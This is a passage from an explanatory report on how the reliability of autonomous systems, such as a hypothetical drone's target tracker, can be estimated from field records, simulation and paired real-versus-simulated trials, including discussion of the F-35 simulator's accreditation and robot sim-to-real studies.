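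In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini complained that readers kept saying they had set a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had set no such limit. The reliability that can be demonstrated depends on the system and on how much testing people can pay for. Faster computers allow far more tests in simulation, although testers must then show that the test equipment itself gives the right answers. Where the evidence is insufficient, Littlewood and Strigini suggested openly accepting a weaker requirement early in a system's life, as a political decision about risk.

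The tracker can still be tested. A system that fails 5 times in 100 is so far from these extremes that a few hundred well-recorded flights would mostly establish how reliable it is. The impossibility results apply to its worst failures, such as flying into a crowd. If people would accept that once in 10 million flights, the developer would need about 30 million flights without it happening to show that the tracker meets that limit, so 100,000 missions would be far too few.

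### The same software under heavier jamming

All these calculations assume that future missions resemble past ones. When they do not, it is sometimes possible to correct for the difference. The overall failure rate is an average of the rates in each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of condition i × failure rate in condition i)

The table applies this to an invented system in two seasons. Its failure rate under each level of jamming stays exactly the same.

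| Jamming | Failure rate | Share of missions, spring | Share of missions, fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Heavy | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **3.55%** | **21.7%** |

The overall rate is six times higher in the fall, although the software has not changed. If the developer had published the three separate rates, a unit buying the system in the fall could have weighted them by its own shares and predicted an overall rate of 21.7 percent.

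A prediction of this kind is only as reliable as the record for the conditions that are about to become common. Suppose the spring record covers 2,000 missions, of which only 100 took place under heavy jamming, and 40 of those failed. With so few flights, the true failure rate under heavy jamming could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent. That uncertainty puts the overall failure rate between about 3 and 4 percent in spring, but between about 17 and 27 percent in the fall prediction. A buyer expecting heavy jamming would learn more from another 100 jammed flights than from another 10,000 easy ones.

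Reweighting cannot account for a condition that nobody recorded. If a new type of jammer appears on a tenth of the fall missions, the software might handle it on all of those missions or none. The overall rate could then be anything from 19.5 to 29.5 percent, and the old record cannot narrow the range.

It also fails if the failure rates change. An enemy who finds a better frequency might push the failure rate under heavy jamming from 40 to 60 percent, which would raise the fall total to 31.7 percent without changing the shares. Rates can also change by accident if the categories are too broad. "Heavy jamming" might cover one jammer that defeats the software 20 percent of the time and another that defeats it 60 percent of the time. If the two were equally common in spring, the record would show a failure rate of 40 percent, but the rate would rise to 50 percent in the fall if the worse one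 then accounted for three-quarters of the heavy jamming.

Narrower categories would fix this, but each would contain fewer flights. Knowing which categories matter also takes some understanding of the system. Sorting a log carefully by jamming strength, for example, would not reveal that a tracker fails when the sun is low. Poddey and colleagues call this problem the representativeness challenge, and a larger sample does not remove it.

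A related mistake can make software look better than people. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor criticized comparing automated driving in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. Suppose commanders in the spring example use the software only when jamming is absent or moderate. It will fail on about 1.6 percent of its missions. Human pilots who perform as well as the software in every condition, but also fly under heavy jamming, will fail on 3.55 percent of theirs. Comparing these two rates would make it seem that the software halves the failure rate.

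*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that when no condition has produced a failure, combining the rule-of-three limits for each condition gives a more pessimistic result than the stated 5 percent chance of error implies. Suppose three equally common conditions each have 100 flights without a failure. Each condition has a failure-rate limit of about 3 percent, so the weighted sum is also about 3 percent. If the mix of conditions stays the same, the 300 flights can instead count as one record, with a limit of about 1 percent. The separate limits are still useful to a unit that expects to meet only one of the conditions.

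### What an update does to the old record

A change in the software can affect every failure rate in the table at once. Littlewood and Strigini discussed the simplest case, in which a program fails, someone repairs the fault, and the program runs again. Most methods for predicting reliability growth assumed that repairs always work. But a bad repair can introduce a new fault, which could be any amount worse than the old one. They could see no way to become confident in the repair other than running the program for a long time without a failure.

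Even successful repairs bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini gave figures from tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289. By the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units, nearly 12 times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054.

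It is even harder to say what an update has changed in a neural network. A programmer who repairs a conventional program can often point to the lines involved and argue that the rest still works as before. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so the new tracker may follow trucks better among trees but, for no obvious reason, worse on bridges.

Safety standards allow some credit for past use. Under IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, a developer can argue that a component is "proven in use." Broadly, the developer has to show that the record comes from the same configuration of the component, used in conditions close to the new ones, and that failures were reliably reported. The record does not automatically apply to a modified component.

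These conditions would be hard for combat software to meet. Suppose Swarmer's 100,000 missions were spread evenly over 20 versions of its software (again an invented number). The latest version would have flown 5,000 missions. If 2 percent of those used the function in question, only 100 flights would be relevant. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3 percent, roughly 1,000 times higher than the 1 in 33,000 that the full total seemed to support.

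*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but recognizes elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Following the standard's recommended practices does not establish such reliability either. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still could not agree on how much reliability could be inferred from following those practices.

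Part of the record can still be useful after an update, though. If a developer changes only the color of a button, the earlier flights are still evidence about the tracker. Conservative Bayesian inference uses some of this old evidence without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the observer's starting beliefs about every possible failure rate, and few people can defend such a complete description. The conservative method requires only a few statements that the assessors can defend, and then assumes the least favorable set of beliefs that fits them.

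Suppose the assessors are 95 percent confident, based on the old record, that the old tracker fails on no more than 1 percent of flights. After studying the update, they are 80 percent confident that the new tracker is no worse. Their doubts of 5 and 20 percent add up to at most 25 percent, so they can start out at least 75 percent confident that the new tracker also fails on no more than 1 percent of flights.

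They now want to be 95 percent confident that it fails on no more than 5 percent of flights. In the least favorable case, a good tracker fails exactly 1 percent of the time and a bad one fails just over 5 percent of the time, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After n clean flights, the assessors' confidence is then

0.75 × 0.99^n / (0.75 × 0.99^n + 0.25 × 0.95^n)

It reaches 95 percent after 45 flights. Someone with no earlier record who used the ordinary upper limit would need 59, so the old record saves 14 flights, which is useful but modest.

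The conservative method no longer saves flights when the target is stricter. To be 95 percent confident that the new tracker fails no more than 2 percent of the time, the assessors would need 182 failure-free flights by the conservative method, compared with 149 for the ordinary limit. This comparison is rough because the two methods define confidence slightly differently. The conservative method needs more flights because it doesn't assume that a good tracker fails less than 1 percent of the time, and it takes many failure-free flights to distinguish a 1 percent failure rate from a 2 percent one.

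The 80 percent is the weakest part of the calculation, which has no basis unless the assessors can justify that figure. They might get some support for it by running both trackers on the same recorded flights, as long as neither was trained on them. For a radically new network, they might have to start at 20 or 30 percent, and the old record would then provide very little evidence that the new network is reliable.

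Researchers at City, University of London have applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of them wrote that the team had reworked RAND's problem to ask how far driving can increase the confidence people already had. He thought this more realistic than looking only at the mileage, since nobody would develop a car without first taking abundant precautions. That is reasonable, but an outsider can check the mileage, while confidence in a company's precautions often rests on documents that only the company has seen.

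### Dividing the inputs into thousands of cells

This starting confidence could come from examining the network itself closely, which is partly why Dong and colleagues designed their reliability model. The model uses the same weighted sum as the jamming example, but replaces the three levels of jamming with a very large number of small cells, each containing inputs that are nearly alike.

To apply the model, assessors first divide all possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They then use recorded data to estimate how often real inputs will fall into each cell. Next, they feed the network many random inputs from each cell and count the misclassifications. Finally, they multiply each cell's error rate by its expected share of use and add up the results, accounting for the uncertainty in both estimates.

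Dong and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem from Siemens, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divided the square into a 250 by 250 grid of cells, each 0.004 wide. A simple average over all 62,500 cells gave an error rate of 0.30 percent. Weighting the cells by expected use raised the rate to 0.49 percent, because the network did worse where inputs were more common.

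This could be very useful when conditions change. A unit that moves from open country to a city could keep the error rates for the cells and replace only the shares, without retesting the network. The method is less convincing for inputs that never appeared in the record, which the cells also cover.

Most cells contain no recorded data and so have no label. The model labels each empty cell by a vote among the network's own answers there. If the network is consistently wrong in a cell, the vote will be wrong too, and the model will count the errors as correct answers. (By contrast, the model treats the network as always failing in cells that contain points with different labels.) Counting errors as correct may help explain why the estimates were so low. On the Siemens problem, the network misclassified 1.8 percent of the points in an ordinary test, nearly four times the model's estimate. On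 another artificial dataset with sparser training data, it misclassified 8 percent, while the model's estimate was 0.83 percent.

The reported uncertainty also looks too small. For the Siemens problem, the published results list a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. The paper's formula gives that limit only if 0.000004 is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88 percent.

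The model also depends on recorded data that reflect real use. Dong and colleagues admit that the data often don't, because developers balance their training data to include enough rare cases. Adding thousands of pictures of trucks in rivers will improve a tracker, but anyone who estimates the operational profile from those pictures will greatly overestimate how often trucks are in rivers.

Images create a further difficulty because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can check them all. For two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, Dong and colleagues used another network to compress each image into a short list of features. They estimated the operational profile from those features and tested only a sample of cells. Testing a cell took about 0.4 seconds for the digits and nearly 7 seconds for the objects.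 At 7 seconds each, 10,000 cells would take about 19 hours, which is feasible, but the final estimate then depends on the assumption that sampling is the only significant source of uncertainty.

The case studies used simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. For the underwater vehicles, the researchers listed ways a mission could go wrong, traced each to failures in particular components, and worked out how often the vision network could misclassify an input before the overall risk became unacceptable. That rate became the target for the cell-by-cell estimate. For the hypothetical tracker, the same procedure would start with losing the truck and work back to how many bad frames in a row would cause that.

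## How simulation produces evidence of reliability

Flying a small drone 30 million times to show that it stays clear of crowds is impractical. A simulator might complete that many flights, but the resulting failure rate describes simulated flights. How well it predicts the failure rate of real flights depends on a series of assumptions, most of which engineers make before the first run.

### From scenarios to a failure rate

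Suppose the maker of the hypothetical tracker wants to simulate 10,000 jammed flights of two minutes each. Its engineers start by writing scenarios. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) defines a drone scenario as the mission's objective, the surroundings, the other people and vehicles present, and whatever makes the task hard, such as wind gusts or foliage that hides the target.

To estimate a failure rate, the engineers have to draw these conditions at random, each about as often as the real unit meets it. These frequencies are an assumed operational profile, and the tracker's overall failure rate will depend heavily on how much woodland the profile includes. The engineers also have to decide which conditions occur together. Wind raises dust, so a program that draws the two independently will produce too few flights with both.

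*Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) proposes choosing some tests without a profile. The method sorts a control program's inputs into classes, so that the program should treat every input in a class the same way. It then tests enough sequences of these classes to guarantee, under certain assumptions about the code, that any faulty version fails at least one test. The paper's example is the controller of a driverless freight train, which receives a single number, 1 or 0, from an obstacle sensor. Tests of the controller's logic cannot show whether that number is right. The drone's tracker does the same job as this sensor, and it is the part most in doubt. Passing these tests also does not give a failure rate.

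Next, the engineers model the camera, the drone and the people in the scene. The simulated camera needs blur, noise and glare, and the simulated drone has to tilt and lag in a gust. The truck driver and the jammer's crew need rules for their behavior. Every model omits details, which is harmless only if those details do not affect the tracker. This is hard to know when the tracker is a neural network, because it may depend on details that no person would notice. For example, a scene can look real to the engineers but lack a faint image compression pattern that the tracker relies on.

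Agrawal and colleagues think existing simulation tools work less well for drones than for cars. Driving simulators can build on lanes and traffic rules, while drones face shifting winds, animals and unreliable satellite signals. Some simulators simulate sensors well but have no good way to change conditions during a flight, and others require a lot of manual work for each scene. They propose having a language model turn a developer's description into scenarios, run them on existing simulators and suggest follow-up tests. The design is at an early stage and has no test results yet.

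Simulator runs, like flights on the same afternoon, may not be independent. If the engineers have built only 100 landscapes and use each one 100 times, a tracker that cannot cope with one of them will fail there repeatedly. The 10,000 runs then count as fewer than 10,000 independent trials.

The engineers also have to decide how long the tracker can lose the truck before a run counts as a failure. The simulator records exactly where the truck was, so scoring is far easier than with combat video, but the number of failures still depends on the limit they choose. A five-second limit might give 400 failures, and a two-second limit might give 700. Some runs will also crash because of bugs in the simulator. If the engineers discard those runs, they are assuming that the tracker would have done as well on them as on the rest. That could easily be wrong, because scenes full of trees are harder both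 to render and to track a truck through.

Four hundred failures in 10,000 independent runs give an estimated failure rate of 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 3.6 to 4.4 percent. A million runs at the same rate would narrow the interval to between 3.96 and 4.04 percent. The interval accounts only for chance variation among simulated flights. If real dust is thicker than simulated dust, the real rate might be 8 percent, and extra runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

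### Making rare failures common

Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, because most runs never meet the conditions that cause them. Suppose the drone hits power lines only when it flies toward a low sun near one. One flight in 1,000 meets those conditions and half of those end in a collision, so the true rate in the simulator is 1 in 2,000. In 10,000 random runs, the engineers would expect about five collisions but could easily see two or eight.

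Importance sampling means choosing the dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then giving each result less weight to compensate. If the engineers put a low sun and a power line into half of the 10,000 runs, they will see about 2,500 collisions. They have made the conditions 500 times too common, so each collision counts as only 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of one:

2,500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0005

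This gives the right answer, 0.05 percent. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is less than 2 percent of that value. Random sampling would need about 6.7 million runs to get a standard error that small.

The weights come from the operational profile, so any error in the profile causes an error in the result. If one real flight in 200 meets a low sun near a power line, the collision rate is five times higher, but the calculated standard error does not reflect this. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about earlier work that used importance sampling to assess self-driving software, because the real distribution of environments is difficult to model and this can bias the resulting guarantees.

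Importance sampling also leaves fewer runs for ordinary conditions, in this case only 5,000. A failure that occurs on one ordinary flight in 10,000 has a 61 percent chance of never appearing in those runs, compared with 37 percent in 10,000 random runs. The method works best when engineers already know which conditions are dangerous.

Testers can use adaptive search, in which a program learns from each run where to look for failures next. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a version for cases where the real target can be tested only a few times but a stand-in can be tested many times. The method combines a model fitted to the target tests with the stand-in's results to estimate how badly the target would do in a candidate scenario. It uses that estimate to help choose which scenario to try next on the target.

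A search like this is excellent for finding faults, but the number of failures it finds does not show how often the system would fail in use. Suppose one version of the drone's software hits power lines in conditions that occur on one flight in 1,000, and a newer version does so only in conditions that occur on one in 100,000. A good search program will find those conditions for both versions, keep testing similar ones, and produce perhaps 300 collisions in 1,000 runs for each, even though the older version would collide 100 times as often in use.

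Weights can correct this only if engineers know how likely the search was to pick each scenario, and that likelihood changes as the search goes on. A simpler solution is to search first, then draw up a fixed sampling plan that concentrates on the weak spots. The engineers then estimate the rate using only new runs under that plan.

### Checking the simulator

None of these methods can reveal that the simulator is wrong, so engineers have to compare it with live trials. Military testers call this cycle model–test–model. Engineers first use the simulator to predict how a trial will go. During the trial they measure the wind, the light and the truck's route, and afterwards they run the simulator again with the measured values. A wrong guess about the weather cannot explain any remaining difference between the simulation and the trial, so they look for its cause in the models and adjust them.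 Finally, they have to persuade the testers that the simulator reproduces the trial well enough.

Suppose the simulator predicts 2 lost trucks in 50 flights and the range trial produces 6. The engineers rerun the simulator with the measured wind and light, and it predicts 3. They then thicken the simulated dust until it predicts 6. This match is no evidence that the simulator is right, because the engineers adjusted the dust to produce it. The extra dust may be making up for something they left out, such as vibration that blurs the camera's images, in which case the simulator will be wrong again in clean air. To test the simulator, they need a new trial in conditions they have not tuned it to match.

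Failure counts are also an imprecise way to compare simulated and live flights. Two failures in 50 live flights would match a simulated rate of 4 percent, but the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. Engineers learn more from each flight by comparing the truck's position in the frame from second to second. Even then, a simulator that closely reproduces ordinary flights can be wrong about the failures.

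Accreditation is a formal decision that a simulator is good enough for a stated use. Accreditation for testing the tracker over farmland would not cover testing it in a city. Civil transport has a similar requirement. Eder and colleagues explain that a developer who wants simulated tests to count toward certification must justify treating the simulator as a trustworthy replica of the vehicle and its surroundings. Their proposal still includes some tests on the real vehicle.

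### The F-35 simulator

The F-35 fighter shows how long this process can take. It has a human pilot, so its testing did not assess autonomy, but its testers had the problem that combat-data companies describe. They needed to test the aircraft against a modern enemy and could not reproduce one on a test range.

The F-35's initial operational test had to come before the Pentagon's decision on full-rate production. In live trials, groups of two, four and eight F-35s flew missions, some against emulators of enemy air-defense radars. But open-air ranges did not have the latest threats, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wanted to see the aircraft face modern enemy systems "in realistic densities." The test plan therefore put 64 trials, or 42 percent of the required mission trials, in the Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland, where pilots sit in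 cockpits surrounded by screens. For these missions, simulation was more realistic than flying on a range, where the aircraft would have faced too few threats, and older ones.

In 2015 the program office moved responsibility for the simulation from Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, to a government team, and expected the simulator to be ready in 2017. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of its annual report for fiscal 2021, the schedule slipped by nearly a year every year for six years. The team had underestimated the work of integrating so many models, including "F-35 In-A-Box," Lockheed Martin's digital copy of the aircraft, and others supplied by outside organizations. A spokeswoman told Defense News (2021) that the program had trouble combining the outside models into a realistic threat environment and with the interactions between the aircraft and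 that environment.

According to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the program office concluded in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities. Three research institutes reviewed the project and in May 2021 recommended more money and more people. By 2022 full-rate production was more than 10 years behind the original plan, a delay that GAO attributed largely to the simulator.

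The team compared both the individual components and the whole simulator with flight-test data to check that the models worked correctly together. In October 2022 the accrediting authority rated 74 percent of the component packages as likely to pass, and only two "must-fix" deficiencies remained. Further checks found more deficiencies, as DOT&E had warned they probably would.

An executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on September 1, 2023. It still had 65 known deficiencies in its models of the aircraft, the battlefield, and friendly and enemy systems. DOT&E assessed the measures for handling them and decided that the testing would be adequate. The trials had waited eight years for a simulator. AFOTEC, the Air Force's test center, announced that the last of the 64 missions took place on September 21.

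That judgment meant only that the simulator was good enough for these trials, not that it was accurate throughout. The testers had turned to simulation because the ranges lacked the full set of enemy defenses, so flight tests could check the simulated aircraft against the real one but could not check the full set of simulated defenses. Confidence in those defenses has to rest on what the United States knows about each enemy system and on assumptions about how the systems would work together in combat.

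Outsiders have little chance to check the outcome because DOT&E's February 2024 report is classified. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. POGO, a watchdog group, obtained a heavily redacted version of the report under the Freedom of Information Act and argues that the Pentagon approved production despite serious unresolved problems.

Accreditation also has to keep up with the aircraft's software. A later version first flew in developmental tests in December 2021, but engineers began adding the matching aircraft model to the simulator only in August 2024. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 chapter, *F-35 Lightning II*, gives early fiscal 2027 as the target for accreditation, about five years after that first flight. A drone is much simpler than an F-35, so its simulator should take far less time to validate. Even so, validation might not keep up if military software and AI models must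 change within days or hours, as Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence*.

The US Navy now also uses the simulator to work out how F-35 pilots should fight alongside combat drones. New Atlas' *US Navy seeks new tactics for combat drone era* reports that pilots can fly more missions in the simulator in a week than on live ranges in a year. But the simulator's 2023 accreditation does not show that simulated drones behave like real ones.

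### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

An imperfect simulator can still help if engineers measure its error and correct for it. Badithela and colleagues do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many easily produced predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. Astronomers can use it, for example, when software has classified a huge number of galaxies and people have checked a few.

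For the tracker, the engineers would draw a random sample of conditions from the operational profile and simulate a flight in each. They would also fly a random subset of these for real, under conditions as close as possible to the simulated ones. Then:

estimate = average simulated failure rate + average of (real − simulated) on the pairs

Each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0. Suppose 10,000 simulated flights fail 4 percent of the time. In 200 further trials, each run both in simulation and in reality, the simulated flights also fail 4 percent of the time, but the real ones fail 8 percent. The estimated real failure rate is 4 + (8 − 4) = 8 percent.

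The 200 real flights alone would have given the same 8 percent, so in this example the simulator can help only by making the estimate more precise. Without it, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. Whether the simulator reduces that error depends on whether it fails on the same flights. There are 16 real failures and 8 simulated ones. If all 8 simulated failures match real ones, the two results differ on only 8 flights and the standard error falls to 1.4 points, a precision that would otherwise take about 375 real flights. If none match, the results differ on 24 flights and the standard error rises to 2.4 points, so the engineers would have had a more precise estimate without the simulator.

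*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this danger with control variates, a technique that multiplies the simulator's contribution by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the full correction above, and 0 leaves the simulator out. The table shows the standard error in percentage points for the same 200 pairs.

| Simulated failures that match real ones | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
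| 8 of 8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 of 8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0 of 8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Even with half of the simulated failures matching, the full correction is slightly worse than using the real flights alone. With the best weight, n pairs and k extra simulated runs, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance of a single real result

Here ρ is the correlation between paired results, which is 0 when the simulated and real results have no linear relationship and 1 when they match perfectly. With the best weight, the variance is never larger than it would be without the simulator, but engineers have to estimate that weight from limited data and may be slightly off. Greatly reducing the number of real flights requires a very good simulator. By this formula, 150 pairs can be as informative as 900 real flights only if the correlation is at least 0.91.

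Badithela and colleagues used a robot arm to measure how many real trials simulation could replace. The arm's control program had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know how well it would handle about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and copied the robot, table and cameras into a simulator. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 percent.

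For a second program, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20 percent. But when the researchers left out the hardest of its four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the saving disappeared. The simulator's results evidently distinguished the hard position from the easier ones but did not predict which attempts from the easier positions would fail. A drone simulator might likewise show that woodland is harder than open ground without showing which flights over open ground will fail.

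The method's guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated cases come from the same population as the pairs. In the robot experiments, the extra objects came from digital libraries, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real objects. This was a reasonable workaround, since no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, but it means the guarantee does not strictly apply. Drone testers would face a similar problem if they flew real trials only on calm days and tested storms in simulation.

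Adding simulated runs helps only up to a point. When the robot study tested up to 50,000 runs, its main method stopped improving within the first 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. This limit is severe for very rare failures. Suppose the simulated rate of collisions with power lines is 0.05 percent and no collision occurs in 200 paired trials, real or simulated. By the rule of three, real collisions that the simulator misses could still occur on up to 1.5 percent of flights, which is 30 times the simulated rate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme cases are critical, but their method does not cover them.

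### Simulators built from recordings

Building simulators by hand is slow, so developers also build them from recordings. In log replay, software recreates a drive or flight recorded by an older version of the system or a human operator, and engineers run the newest version through it. This helps old records keep some of their value after an update.

Replay becomes less reliable as soon as the new version behaves differently from the one that was recorded. If the old tracker kept the drone 100 meters from the truck and the new one approaches to 40 meters, the log contains no images from that distance. The driver might also have turned off the road if the drone had come that close. Some replay systems generate new sensor data and let other vehicles react, but a model produces those reactions, so they are not recorded behavior.

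An action-conditioned video model is a generative model that predicts the next camera frames from earlier frames and the robot's actions. It can create a new scene from a picture or a written description, without anyone modeling each object by hand. Badithela and colleagues caution that such models still hallucinate and struggle to capture real-world dynamics. A simulated truck might drive behind a barn and come out as a slightly different truck, and evaluators would then wrongly blame the tracker for losing it.

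*DreamFAR* (2026) compares a learned simulator with a real robot on three tasks: folding a T-shirt, clearing plates into a bin and tossing plastic bottles into a bin. For each combination of task and control program, researchers ran 32 attempts in reality and 32 in the simulator, and scored how much of the task the robot completed. Across the six combinations, the average real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.71. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because with only six points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to almost perfect. The comparison also uses averages, whereas the pairing method requires real and simulated results to agree on individual attempts.

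Programs also tended to score higher in the simulator than on the real robot. In one T-shirt attempt, the simulated robot reached every stage of the fold 5 to 10 seconds before the real one did. These scores could help a developer choose between two programs, but they would overstate how reliable either one is. The simulator was more clearly useful for training. On a task with bags of chips, a program trained on both real and simulated demonstrations did nearly twice as well as one trained only on the real ones.

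More recordings should improve a simulator's images and physics, but they cannot make up for flights missing from the data. If the tracker's developer trains a simulator on the 600 memory cards that came back, the model will learn mostly from flights that ended well. If tracker failures brought down many of the other 400 drones, the simulated flights will crash less often than real ones, no matter how many the developer generates.

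Recordings also do not show how an enemy will respond to software that has not flown yet, even if a model can generate new jamming tactics. Sofia and colleagues, at the Munich research institute fortiss, want to adapt civilian simulation methods for military use and say that the methods still need validation under adversarial conditions. Their plan calls for adversarial testing to begin in 2026–2027 and for validation under real operational conditions in 2029–2030.

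## Experiments that compare simulation with reality

Engineers can run the same system in simulation and in the real world to test whether the simulated results carry over. In 2020, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, the American Automobile Association and LG Electronics published such an experiment with a driverless car and a pedestrian dummy. The experiment was small, and simulators have improved since, but the results list every run on the track.

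### A hesitant pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a single situation in which a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops briefly in the road and then walks on. They built a digital copy of a test track in Concord, California, from laser scans and photographs, and ran the open-source driving software Apollo through 1,294 versions of the scene in it. The versions differed in how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far he walked before stopping and how long he stood there. The researchers counted a version as unsafe if the car's center came within 2.5 meters of the pedestrian's, and about 2 percent were unsafe.

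The group then chose seven versions to repeat on the real track, where a Lincoln sedan running Apollo drove them 23 times in all.

| Result in the simulator | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the top row, the car hit the dummy.

The simulator was useful for finding problems. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs. If they had picked versions at random, they would have needed an average of two such days to test one that the simulator had marked as unsafe.

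The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often the car would fail. Suppose real pedestrians behaved like the 1,294 simulated ones, and each group of cases failed as often as it did on the track. In 1,000 encounters, the simulator would mark 20 as unsafe, and about 12 of those would be unsafe in reality. The other 980 would fail at a rate of 1 in 15, or about 65 times, so most of the unsafe encounters would be ones the simulator had passed. The estimate of 65 is probably too high, because the researchers chose most of the "safe" runs from the edge of the unsafe region. But only five runs tested cases well inside the safe region, and although none failed, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent.

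Individual runs also sometimes differed greatly from the simulation. In one version, the simulated car stayed 5.85 meters from the pedestrian, while the real car came within 1.94 meters on one run and stayed about 6 meters away on two others. In another version, the closest approach on the track ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 meters.

Some of this variation came from the equipment. For example, someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove that effect, the group measured what the dummy did in four runs and simulated each run five times with the measured values. The real and simulated paths still differed by at most 5 to 11 in each run, on a scale that combines errors in meters and seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by only 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modeled a slight uphill slope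 badly. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough for its results alone to guarantee anything about the real car.

### What a high correlation proves

Most of the newer paired experiments use robot arms, which can repeat a task many times without expensive collisions. Researchers measure how often each of several control programs succeeds in the simulator and on the real robot, then report the correlation between the two sets of scores. Many of these correlations are high. But simulator scores can correlate perfectly with real ones and still give a very inaccurate estimate of reliability, as three invented versions of the drone's tracker show.

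| Tracker | Success in the simulator | Success in real flights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 78% |
| B | 90% | 60% |
| C | 84% | 42% |

The correlation is exactly 1, because every 6-point difference in the simulator corresponds to an 18-point difference in reality. The simulator also ranks the trackers correctly. But it overstates their success rates by 30 points on average. A manufacturer who quoted the simulated figure for tracker A would promise 4 failures in 100 flights, when the real number is 22.

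*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which presents a simulator for a surgical robot, defines the mean bias error as the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. By this measure, simulation overstates the success rates of the three trackers by an average of 30 points.

Ranking errors matter more to a developer who only has to choose the best version. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) and *SimFoundry* (2026) both measure them with mean maximum rank violation. For each program, this measure records the largest real performance gap between that program and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order with it. Swapping two trackers that really succeed 60 and 62 percent of the time counts as an error of only 2 points, while swapping trackers A and C would count as an error of 36. The measure is zero for the table above, despite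 the 30-point bias.

*RoboWorld* (2026) reports the closest match between simulated and real results. It uses a learned model to generate what the robot's cameras would see, and it simulated trials of eight control programs from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The simulated results had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. With only eight programs, the true correlation could be lower, but it is unlikely to be below about 0.94. The simulations took 100 hours on a high-end Nvidia chip, and the correlation rose with the number of trials.

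*PolaRiS* (2025) also reports a strong correlation with RoboArena, but cautions that its simulated tasks cover only a small part of what the real trials test. The simulated tasks leave out much of the work with soft objects and complicated contact, which simulators still handle badly, so the paper says that simulation does not entirely replace real trials. It also found that video models needed further progress before they could evaluate robots on varied tasks. *RoboWorld*'s result seven months later suggests that video models are improving quickly, although the two studies ran different tests.

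Two other studies give some idea of the absolute error. *WorldComposer* (2026) compared four programs on three tasks and found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success, with most simulated results close to the real ones. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) started its real and simulated trials from the same 20 arrangements of objects. The correlations were strong on all four tasks, but programs scored slightly higher in the simulator than in reality, as they did in *DreamFAR*'s simulator.

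*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* argues that this bias does not make the simulator less useful, because a program that does much better in simulation will probably also do better in reality. That is a fair argument when choosing between programs, but even a small bias matters for a claim about reliability. If a tracker succeeds 95 percent of the time in a simulator that overstates its success rate by 3 percentage points, it will fail on 8 real flights in 100 instead of 5, which is 60 percent more failures.

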